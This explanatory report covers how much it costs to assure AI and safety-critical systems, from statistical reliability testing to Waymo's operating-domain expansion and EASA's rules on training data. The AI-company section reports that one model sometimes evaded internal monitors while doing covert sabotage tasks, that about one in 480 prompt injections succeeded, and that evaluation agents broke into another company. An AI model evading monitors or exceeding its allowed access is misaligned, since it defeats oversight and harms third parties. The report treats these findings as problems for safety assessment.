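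Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Butler and Finelli also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. For one program, they estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take 340,000 years.

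Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with prior belief. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should expect another 1,000 with even odds. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as the record of the development method. By the same kind of reasoning, a method that has succeeded in all of its first ten projects has only an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, and statisticians have since found conservative ways to do it, but Littlewood and Strigini didn't expect it to make up a shortfall of several orders of magnitude.

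Their argument concerns extreme failure rates, and more modest ones can be measured. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a system that rarely receives an input but runs quickly in tests. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A neural network can also be tested quickly, because a tester can replay recorded inputs much faster than real time. At ten images a second, 3 billion hours of video contain about 10^14 images. If a chip costs $3 an hour and processes an image in a millisecond, running them all would cost about $90 million, which a large aircraft programme could conceivably afford. But nobody has 3 billion hours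 of representative video with the right answers attached. A simulator could generate the video, but the test result would then depend on how realistic the simulator was.

Combining components is another way to avoid the formula. Showing that each of two networks fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 6,000 trials in total. If their failures were independent, both would fail together less than once in a million uses, which would take 3 million trials to show directly. Both papers reject the independence assumption for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written versions of a program improved reliability, but much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. Networks trained on similar data probably have hard inputs in common too.

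A safer approach is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. When Littlewood and Strigini were writing, British nuclear industry guidelines didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Testing to that limit takes 30,000 failure-free trials, and separate safety mechanisms must provide any further protection the system needs. The pilot does the same for the braking system.

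### When more hazards cost more

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating their death rate to within 20%, if it were the same as the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

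Human drivers also had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The formula gives about 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. Testing for each outcome separately would take about 280 million miles, but 275 million are enough for all three because the same miles count toward each. At the human rate, those miles would include about 520 crashes, plenty to measure the crash rate. The rarest outcome therefore sets the mileage, and the other two add little beyond the work of recording them.

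The saving grows with the number of hazards. For ten hazards, each with a tolerable rate of one in a million, separate tests take 30 million trials. If the same trials can test for all ten hazards, 3 million are enough for 95% confidence in each claim, and 5.3 million for 95% confidence in all ten together.

The same trials can test for several hazards only if each hazard has a reasonable chance of occurring in them. A mile driven on an empty motorway doesn't test whether a car would hit a pedestrian, and a million requests for recipes don't test whether a chatbot would help with a weapon.

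### Threat by threat at the AI companies

The companies that build the most capable models organise much of their safety evidence by threat, and many of these threats need their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 assesses three areas under the company's main safety policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment (a model pursuing harmful aims of its own). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats sabotage by a model as a separate threat, describing it and then making numbered claims. The first claim is about what to expect, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training.

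Evidence about one threat is seldom much use in assessing another. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports ten kinds of test for biological weapons alone, including virology questions, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and a test of whether it can evade DNA-order screening. None of these measures whether the model can break into a computer network. Testing for that requires different tasks, tools and specialists, so covering a new threat of this kind adds nearly the full cost of another evaluation.

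OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses both separate and shared tests. Harms such as self-harm and violence have separate test sets, and another six sets cover users under 18. As a shared test, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, Codex, and looked for any serious misaligned behaviour. Astra received roughly half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had received none, the formula would have supported a rate below about one in 18,000 tasks of that kind. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

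The formula works less well for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can keep trying. Astra withstood 99.79% of OpenAI's automated prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, so about one in 480 succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a success rate of one in 100,000 per attempt, and showing this would take 300,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for the kinds of attack tested.

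### When "the model cannot do this" expires

A developer can avoid much of this work by showing that a model is incapable of the harmful task. A model that can't design a weapon can't help anyone else design one, however they prompt it. The developer can then rely on one set of capability tests instead of gathering evidence about users, safeguards and attacks.

The argument fails once the tests stop supporting it, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI could no longer make the same argument about cyber attacks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in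 its Preparedness Framework, which links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The system card confirmed that Astra had reached that level when OpenAI released the model on 3 September. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

OpenAI then had to argue that its safeguards would contain a model capable of serious harm. According to the card, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated the model more strictly, monitored every run in which it used tools, and delayed internal use until it had been through alignment tests. Staff had to pause any work that didn't comply. OpenAI also planned to limit access to the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers at first.

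Some of these costs recur. OpenAI also monitors customers' tool-using runs, at "significant compute cost" according to the card, so this cost rises with use as well as with each release. The safeguards also need testing. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage tasks without being noticed, the model could sometimes evade the internal monitors, so an assessor who relies on monitoring has to examine the monitor as well as the model.

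The cost of assuring a model depends on the safety argument, and one model can need two arguments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so only Fable's safety case can rely on them.

Developers can also argue that a model is safe by comparing it with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This argument is also cheap, but developers can't use it for a model that is more capable than those already assessed.

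### Splitting the list, and what it leaves out

The main difficulty with hazards as a cost driver is that their number depends on the analyst. "Cyber attack" could be one hazard, or a dozen if the analyst separates ransomware, attacks on power grids and so on. A supplier that must test each hazard separately could save money by merging several into one.

Splitting the tolerated failure rate among separate hazards can also increase the amount of testing much faster than the number of hazards. Suppose people will accept one harmful failure of any kind in a million uses. Testing for all kinds together takes 3 million failure-free trials. If the analyst divides the allowance equally among ten hazards, each may occur only once in ten million uses, and testing for it takes 30 million trials. Ten separate tests then take 300 million trials, a hundred times as many, although the system and the overall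 limit are the same.

Some splitting is unavoidable, because a safety case needs specific claims. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) states that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Regulators can limit the analyst's freedom by fixing the tolerable failure rate for each level of severity, as they do in aviation, but AI companies set their own thresholds.

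Hazards missing from the analysis are a more serious problem, because nobody tests for them. In an earlier analysis of the aircraft braking system, another team treated a missing alert as equivalent to a loss of the alert function. Pai points out that an alert can also be missing while all the equipment is working, as happens when the network overlooks a sign. His own requirements assume that no other sign resembles a "No Entry" sign, and he says they are too optimistic because they leave out false detections.

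Littlewood and Strigini suggest assigning a probability to such assumptions. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the fault tree lacks an important branch, a cautious assessor can assume that the system always fails if it does. For the braking system, the failure rate the assessor can claim then rises from one in 5,000 to about one in 830. More tests for the hazards already on the list would barely improve that rate.

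Hazards can also arise before a product reaches customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and evaluation. A hazard list limited to customers' use of the model would not have included this hazard.

Testing in realistic use partly answers this objection, because testers can count a crash even if nobody had listed its cause. If a system completes 3 million representative uses without causing harm, the tester can be 95% confident that harmful failures of all kinds together occur less than once in a million uses. This doesn't help with biological weapons, because nobody can responsibly wait for real attempts. The result also applies only to the environment in which the system was used. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability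 in another, so driving 275 million miles in one sunny city would not establish the death rate on icy mountain roads.

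## Operating conditions as the cost driver for autonomous vehicles

Safe driving in sunny Phoenix is weak evidence that a self-driving car will be safe on icy roads, so its makers need new evidence before it carries passengers in a snowy city. If the next city is as warm and dry as Phoenix, most of the old evidence should still apply. On this view, the effort of assurance rises with the number of different conditions in the car's operational design domain (ODD), regardless of the network's size, and a new city adds to that effort only if it brings new conditions.

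The robotaxi company Waymo is a good test of whether operating conditions drive the cost of assurance. Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that it is building one system for all conditions, so network size can't easily explain why some expansions took much longer than others. Neither Waymo nor its regulators present the operational design domain (ODD) as a cost model, so we have to infer the cost from the testing they do.

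### How many conditions an ODD contains

California's regulations define an operational design domain by its geographic area, types of road, speed range, weather, time of day and any other limits. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*, part of a filing with the state, covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at any speed limit and any hour, in all rain and fog. It rules out driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. A car that encounters conditions outside its limits has to reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over somewhere safe.

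A test planner would add other factors, such as the amount of traffic, and divide each factor into levels. Weather might have four levels: clear, rain, fog and high wind. With d factors at k levels each, there are k^d combinations, so ten factors with four levels each give 4^10, or 1,048,576.

If most failures depend on only one or two conditions, such as a low sun on a wet road, testers need far fewer tests. They can use a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of levels for every pair of factors at least once. Ten factors with four levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them because it sets all ten factors at once.

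No set can have fewer than 16 tests, since any two factors alone have 16 combinations. It is possible with 28, if we number each factor's levels from 1 to 4:

1. Sixteen tests, suitably arranged, cover every pair among the first five factors.
2. In those same tests, factor 6 copies the level of factor 1, factor 7 copies factor 2, and so on. This covers all the other pairs except those in which a factor and its copy have different levels.
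3. Two levels can differ in 12 ways. For each, the planner adds a test with factors 1 to 5 at one level and factors 6 to 10 at the other.

Adding snow as a fifth weather level creates 262,144 new combinations (4^9) but only 36 new pairs, one for each of the four levels of the other nine factors. Four tests cover these pairs, each combining snow with the other nine factors all set to the same level, from 1 to 4. Expanding to a second city with the same conditions creates no new combinations, although it does add streets.

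| ODD | Combinations | Pairs | Tests to cover all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,048,576 | 720 | 28 |
| With snow | 1,310,720 | 756 | 32 |
| With snow and a second city | 1,310,720 | 756 | 32 |

Each of these tests is a set of conditions that a tester would have to run many times. At 3,000 failure-free runs per test, enough to support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, the original ODD needs 84,000 runs. Snow adds 12,000, and the second city adds none.

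Four extra tests for snow are probably too few. A car might cope with snow at night, snow on a hill and a hill at night, but fail on a snowy hill at night. Covering every three-way combination that includes snow takes between 16 and 28 tests. Repeating the original 28 with snow falling in all of them would be enough. Snow also comes in many forms. Waymo's article lists light dustings, whiteouts, icy patches and snow piled along the roadside. If a planner made five levels out of these, covering the pairs would take 20 extra tests.

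A second city adds no combinations only if location is left off the list of factors, although California's definition includes it. If "city" were one of the ten factors, a fifth city would add exactly as many combinations as snow. The arithmetic can't show whether location belongs on the list, but Waymo's record gives some indication.

### New conditions took Waymo longer than new cities

In 2025, Waymo served five cities, and one of its product directors told Smart Cities Dive that it had "not yet validated" its system for driverless operation in snow. By November 2026, it had tripled the number of cities to 15 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but it was still testing in snow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

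By October 2025 Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It practised losing grip on closed courses and kept working in simulation after the snow had melted. Hunt (2026) reports in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* that the company filmed its cars the following winter on slushy streets in six places, including Philadelphia, Detroit and New York.

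Waymo was also slow to open freeways to the public. Waymo (2024) reported millions of miles of freeway experience with a specialist on board and a year of increased testing with passenger cars. It didn't offer public freeway rides until November 2025, and then only to some paying riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). The ODD that California approved in March 2025 already included freeways, so Waymo wasn't waiting for that approval during the last eight months. Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann explained that critical events are rarer on freeways, so it takes longer to see how the system handles them, as the industry site EVMagz reported.

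Cities, by contrast, opened in batches. Waymo began public rides in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on the same day in February 2026, according to SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the company announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five areas it already served, all to open within a week.

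The service Waymo opened in Denver in September apparently did not cover driving in snow, since the company was still testing for winter in November. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that Waymo did not say whether its cars would drive in snow. Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, against under five in Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city. The first Denver service area was 60 square miles, according to CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver*, which is about a quarter of the territory Waymo added elsewhere in that one week of October.

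| Expansion | What was new | Road testing before the first public riders |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego | No obvious new weather or type of road | At most 8 months |
| Denver | Colder climate, apparently without snow driving | About 12 months |
| Freeways | High speeds | Almost 3 years |
| Snow | Snow and ice on the road | Unfinished after at least two winters |

The San Diego figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026), which dates the first tests with a safety driver to early 2026. The Denver figure is the ten months that Metzger counted in July in *No-mo drivers* (2026), plus two months.

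The pattern fits the ODD view well, but time is a poor measure of cost. Snow falls for only part of the year, so even a well-funded programme has to wait for it. Waymo may also have preferred warm cities for commercial reasons. Opening four cities on one day may have cost four times as much as opening one, if four teams worked in parallel.

### The work Waymo repeats in each city

Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable to new environments" in its ODD statement, but says it completes a thorough validation before it operates without drivers in any new area. The statement gives no mileage, pass mark or cost. The snow article is equally vague. It says service expands once the technology has passed Waymo's Safety Framework, with rules about when the cars may run in local conditions. Without numbers, an outsider can't work out how much it costs to validate a new city or how close snow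 driving is to approval.

Waymo prepared for Denver by mapping the roads, training the driving system, hiring local teams and talking to residents, according to the Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to California's utilities commission says the company also identifies the applicable traffic laws, studies how people drive in each new area and updates its software accordingly.

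Waymo then widens access in stages. In San Diego, it tested with a safety driver, gave driverless rides to employees, and then invited members of the public in September 2026. It opened the service to everyone on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Each stage gives Waymo a chance to find local problems while few people are exposed to them.

So a city with no new conditions still costs something. A more realistic version of the ODD model would be

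cost of expansion = (new conditions × cost per condition) + (new cities × local cost)

The local cost might well be smaller than the cost of snow for one city. But it recurs with each new city, so a company planning for hundreds of cities could end up spending more on it than on snow.

### What regulators want redone

*Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised in April 2026, requires a manufacturer to log a minimum number of autonomous test miles on public roads before it can get a permit, and more miles before it can make certain changes to that permit.

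| Vehicle | Miles for a first permit | Miles for an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and other light vehicles | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000 with a driver and 500,000 without | 250,000 |

The manufacturer must spread the minimum 25,000 test miles throughout the intended operational design domain (ODD). The minimum does not rise for a larger addition to the ODD or a larger network. At 25 miles per hour, those miles take 1,000 hours, or $50,000 in wages for a test driver paid $50 an hour.

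The 25,000-mile minimum is cheap to meet because it is weak evidence of safety. Driving that far without a crash shows, with 95% confidence, that the car crashes less than once every 8,300 miles or so. Human drivers have one reported crash about every 526,000 miles, and RAND estimated that it would take 275 million miles to show that a car matches their death rate. The minimum can reveal a car that is plainly not ready, but the rest of the evidence for safety has to come from other sources.

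The DMV therefore also requires a description of an updated safety case, with data from road tests or simulation. It must cover functional safety (what happens when parts fail), the safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that applicants need only describe how the evidence supports the safety case, because the evidence may be long and technical. The effort of updating the safety case presumably depends on how many of the old claims still hold. Most might hold in a similar city, but snow would affect claims about braking, sensors, road markings and the behaviour of other drivers.

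California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, requires an operator to submit an updated Passenger Safety Plan if its plans would materially change how it protects passengers. Waymo did so in January 2026, after the DMV had approved its expansion into areas including San Diego and Sacramento and its use of a new vehicle, the Ojai. The plan covers matters such as rider education, customer support and emergencies. Most of this is the same wherever the cars run, so to satisfy the Commission, an expanding operator mainly has to revise its existing plan.

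In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle design before sale, and this type approval covers the weather in which the system may operate. A manufacturer that wanted to add snow would presumably need the authority to review the design again. In the United States, according to TNW, companies decide the weather limits themselves. The difference is smaller in California, where the DMV approved the ODD that excludes widespread snow.

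UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case and lists topics the case should address, including the operational design domain (ODD). It sets no test mileage or pass mark. When the ODD changes, the developer has to work out which claims the change affects and renew the evidence for those. This comes closest to tying cost to each new condition, but the cost also depends on how the developer built the argument. If all the claims rest on one large set of mixed test drives, even a small change may force the developer to re-examine every claim.

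### Local streets and combined conditions

Location might belong on the list of factors after all. Boston's chief of streets, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, objected to robotaxis partly because many of the city's streets are narrow and don't follow a grid, and because it has unusually many pedestrians and cyclists. A planner could reasonably add street width and the number of cyclists to the ODD as conditions instead, but each new factor with four levels multiplies the number of combinations by four, and somebody has to notice that the factor matters before the cars are deployed.

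The effect of operating conditions also varies by city. Waymo says it is learning how each city responds to snow, since road clearance and closures vary. Driving in snow is a different problem where side streets are ploughed by morning than where they are left for a week. Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo should collect four seasons of data in the Northeast before carrying paying riders there.

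Waymo is more optimistic. *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, by Fish, reports that after a mild winter in Denver, the company told the local television station Denver7 that storms in other cities had prepared its whole fleet. If that is right, Waymo has to pay to assure its vehicles for snow only once. Its caution about driving in snow suggests that it isn't yet sure.

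### Rare events in an unchanged ODD

Waymo has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022, and its California operational design domain covers "all rain". In November 2026, heavy rain flooded some of the city's streets, and several cars stalled or blocked traffic. Waymo therefore suspended the service, even though neither the city nor the approved weather conditions had changed.

Waymo had already had trouble with floods. In May 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) reports that Waymo updated the software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. The update may have been inadequate everywhere, or floods may look different from one city to the next. Only the second explanation would be a reason not to treat flooding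 as a single condition that a developer can deal with once.

Construction zones caused similar trouble on freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars entered construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*. On 5 November three of its cars drove into another construction zone. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV barred driverless Waymos from California's freeways on 11 November. It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its fixes work.

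After the ban, Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin but kept operating on city streets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company evidently thought that a failure on a Californian freeway was stronger evidence about freeways in Florida than about city streets in San Francisco, which supports counting by condition. But a planner who treated "freeway" as one level of one factor would have missed the problem with construction zones, because most miles of freeway have no construction.

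More driving also turns up more rare events, even within the same ODD. A danger that occurs once in a million miles would probably not occur in the DMV's 25,000 test miles, but would have occurred about 200 times in the 200 million miles that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by February 2026.

Whether a larger fleet raises the cost of assurance depends on what people will tolerate. If they accept a fixed rate of harm per mile, a larger fleet needs no stronger evidence. If they accept only a fixed number of serious accidents a year, the tolerable rate per mile falls as the fleet grows. To limit serious accidents to one a year, a fleet that drives 10 million miles annually would need about 30 million failure-free test miles. A fleet that drives 100 million would need about 300 million, even on the same streets and in the same weather, because the calculation does not include the number of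 cities or operating conditions.

### Shrinking the ODD

A developer can also cut the cost by excluding some operating conditions. Under its filing, Waymo can restrict operations at certain times, in certain weather or around particular road features, and it now suspends service before some storms. This saves money by reducing what the system does, unlike merging hazards on a list or shortening a set of test tasks, so customers and regulators can see what they have lost.

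Excluding a condition from the operational design domain (ODD) works only if the operator or the car recognises the boundary in time. A forecast can predict a storm hours ahead, but it can't predict every blocked drain or roadworks that began ten minutes ago. A developer that excludes flooded roads from the ODD does not have to show that its cars can drive through them, but it still has to show that they can recognise a flooded road and stop, which means testing them near floods.

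## Training data as the unit of assurance in aviation

A car is unlikely to recognise a flooded road unless its developers trained it on pictures of floods, so a list of operating conditions is also a list of data to collect. Aviation regulators base their approach to machine learning on this link. This link implies that assurance work increases with the amount of data needed to represent every condition in the ODD, whatever the size of the network. EASA publishes no cost figures, so the cost has to be inferred from the tasks it sets.

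Aviation bodies turned to data because nobody can trace a trained network back to requirements in the way DO-178C demands for code. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, gives this problem as a reason for a new standard. But engineers can still inspect the examples the network learned from. If none of the training pictures shows a runway in fog, a reviewer can notice and a developer can add some. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

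Developers still have to put the program that runs the finished network through the usual software process, so the work on data adds to the existing costs.

### EASA's learning assurance, step by step

EASA calls its process learning assurance. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, lists the objectives a developer should meet and suggests ways of meeting them. For a network that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera, the process would go roughly like this:

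1. The developer describes the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the whole system will work, such as the airports and the weather.
2. Engineers refine this into an ODD for the network alone. They add factors that matter only to the network, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration, and record which factors limit each other.
3. They write requirements for the data, covering its accuracy, resolution, origin and labelling, its protection from corruption, and how fully it must represent the ODD.
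4. They collect pictures, mark the runway in each one and clean up the results, keeping a record that lets someone else repeat every change.
5. They check that the data are complete (every part of the ODD has enough examples) and representative (the examples follow the right distribution).
6. They divide the pictures into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the network, and a test set that they keep for the end.
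7. They train the network and state how much worse it might perform on new data than on the data they used.
8. They measure its performance on the test set, then check that small disturbances don't change its answers and that it copes with fog, snow and other difficult cases.
9. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware, repeat the tests, and confirm that the test set covered the whole ODD.

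EASA says that preparing the data takes "a very significant part of the effort" and that labelling pictures can be laborious. Developers may also have to repeat some of this work. If they fix a weakness they found with the test set, they have used that set to improve the network, so it may no longer be independent, and EASA warns that they may need a new one.

For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. This condition is weak for video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points but nearly the same picture. A developer who wants a fair test should therefore keep all the frames from a flight in the same set.

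EASA's rules on reuse also suggest that data account for much of the work. A developer who moves an approved model to another airport has to collect, label and check data for the conditions that differ. EASA expects no new data if the developer only moves the model to a new computer, although much of the testing has to be repeated.

### How far the rules have got

EASA's concept paper isn't binding, but the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA says the NPA responds to part of the EU's AI Act and proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the NPA's subjects. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory team at CAE, a flight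 training company, describes the requirements as high-level and independent of any technology. The details on data will therefore presumably come from guidance and industry standards.

Comments on the NPA closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, planned for 2026, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and advanced automation.

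The industry standard is behind schedule too. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee still hoped to publish in June 2026. By October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, listed ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December. Its supporting information and use cases should follow in June 2027. If the committee misses its December target, developers will start 2027 with a draft standard, proposed rules and non-binding guidance.

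Both bodies are starting with less critical software. The standard covers software only up to level C (major failures). EASA will initially accept models trained on labelled data up to the same level, and models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. Nobody has yet shown that controlling the training data is enough to assure software whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

### How many samples fill an ODD

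One method EASA suggests for checking completeness is to divide each factor's range into bins, which turns the ODD into a grid of cells, and count the samples in each cell. EASA doesn't say how many bins to use or how many samples a cell needs.

Suppose the ODD for the runway detector has five factors: distance, angle of approach, height of the sun, visibility and width of the runway. If each factor is divided into six bins, the grid has 6^5 = 7,776 cells. At 300 images per cell, the developer needs 2,332,800 images. Three hundred is reasonable for a test set because, by the trial-count formula, that many correct answers in a row support an error rate below 1% in that cell with 95% confidence.

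At $50 an hour and one minute per picture, labelling them all would cost about $1.9 million. A sixth factor would raise the totals to 14 million pictures and $11.7 million. By this calculation, a network with a thousand times as many parameters would need the same number of pictures. EASA also expects the training and validation sets to be complete, so at the same density the five-factor example would need about 7 million pictures across the three sets.

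Engineers know the number of cells early, since they write the ODD before they collect most of the data. But a supplier can easily reduce it by using wider bins. With three bins per factor instead of six, the grid has 243 cells, and the number of samples falls by a factor of 32. EASA expects experts to review the factors and their ranges, which limits the supplier's choices but doesn't determine how fine the bins should be.

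A different reading of EASA's guidance reduces the work further. For the final check on performance, EASA suggests covering "all pairs of ODD parameters". The five factors form ten pairs, each with 36 combinations of bins, or 360 in total. Each picture counts towards ten of these combinations, so 10,800 evenly spread pictures give each combination an average of 300. The full grid requires 216 times as many. The cost therefore depends heavily on which kind of coverage the authority accepts.

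Real flights are not spread evenly across the cells, so completeness and representativeness conflict. If a cell occurs in only one picture in 100,000, a developer who samples at random needs about 30 million pictures to get 300 from that cell. Developers can instead seek out rare conditions, alter existing pictures or generate artificial ones. EASA accepts all of these methods, though it prefers the test set to be real data, supplemented by artificial data where appropriate. A test set with extra rare cases does not show how often the network will fail in ordinary service unless the developer weights the results to match real use.

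### Shrinking the grid for VerticalCAS

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried to make a full grid manageable for VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Five variables describe each encounter with another aircraft, the intruder.

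| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 kinds | 9 | 1 |
| Total cells | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The researchers used a single bin for each of two variables. They left out the previous advisory because it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft, and they fixed the intruder's vertical speed because the intruder flew level in all their scenarios.

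They then used physics to remove more cells. The aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second, and a near miss means passing within 100 feet vertically. With ten seconds left, an intruder more than about 633 feet above or below is out of reach, so the researchers dropped those cells. With more than about 26 seconds left, the whole altitude range is within reach, so this rule removes nothing. They also dropped every cell in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Together these rules cut the grid from 192,000 cells to 76,416, a 60.2% reduction. Judging by the shape of the grid, the altitude rule removes about a fifth of the cells and the rule about moving apart removes half of the rest.

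The team then checked 1.97 million records from its earlier simulations against the grid. The records fell into 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, and into 2,001 (2.6%) of the 76,416 that remained after the cuts. Occupied cells held about 300 records each on average, while 97% of the full grid was empty. The earlier simulations weren't designed to fill a grid, but the result is still a good reason not to measure assurance by the volume of data. The method also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

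The 60% reduction is useful, but it is much smaller than the 288-fold reduction from fixing two variables. Fixing them narrows the claim, because tests with a level intruder provide little evidence about a climbing one. Restoring the intruder's 32 bins would bring the grid back to about 6.1 million cells before the physical rules apply.

Stefani and colleagues say that their reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination. Their claim is convincing for conflicts that are already developing, but the network could also create a conflict. It might tell a pilot to climb when the aircraft is safely descending away from an intruder, and tests that omit aircraft moving apart would miss this error.

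Stefani and colleagues also count a cell as covered once it contains a single sample. They acknowledge that this shows someone tested the region, not that the network behaves correctly there. Putting one sample in each empty cell would take about 74,000 new samples, whereas 300 samples in every cell would take about 23 million. They describe the work as a proof of concept and haven't yet tried the method on an ODD with many factors.

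### Parameter count returns in generalisation bounds

A network can score well on its training data by memorising it, so EASA also asks developers for a generalisation bound. The bound is a limit, with a stated confidence, on the gap between the error rate in development and the error rate on new data from the same source. This is the only part of EASA's process where the size of the network could determine how much data a developer needs.

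The classical bound uses the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of examples that networks of a given design could fit perfectly however someone labelled them. With VC dimension d, n training examples and a probability δ of being wrong, EASA gives the bound as

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

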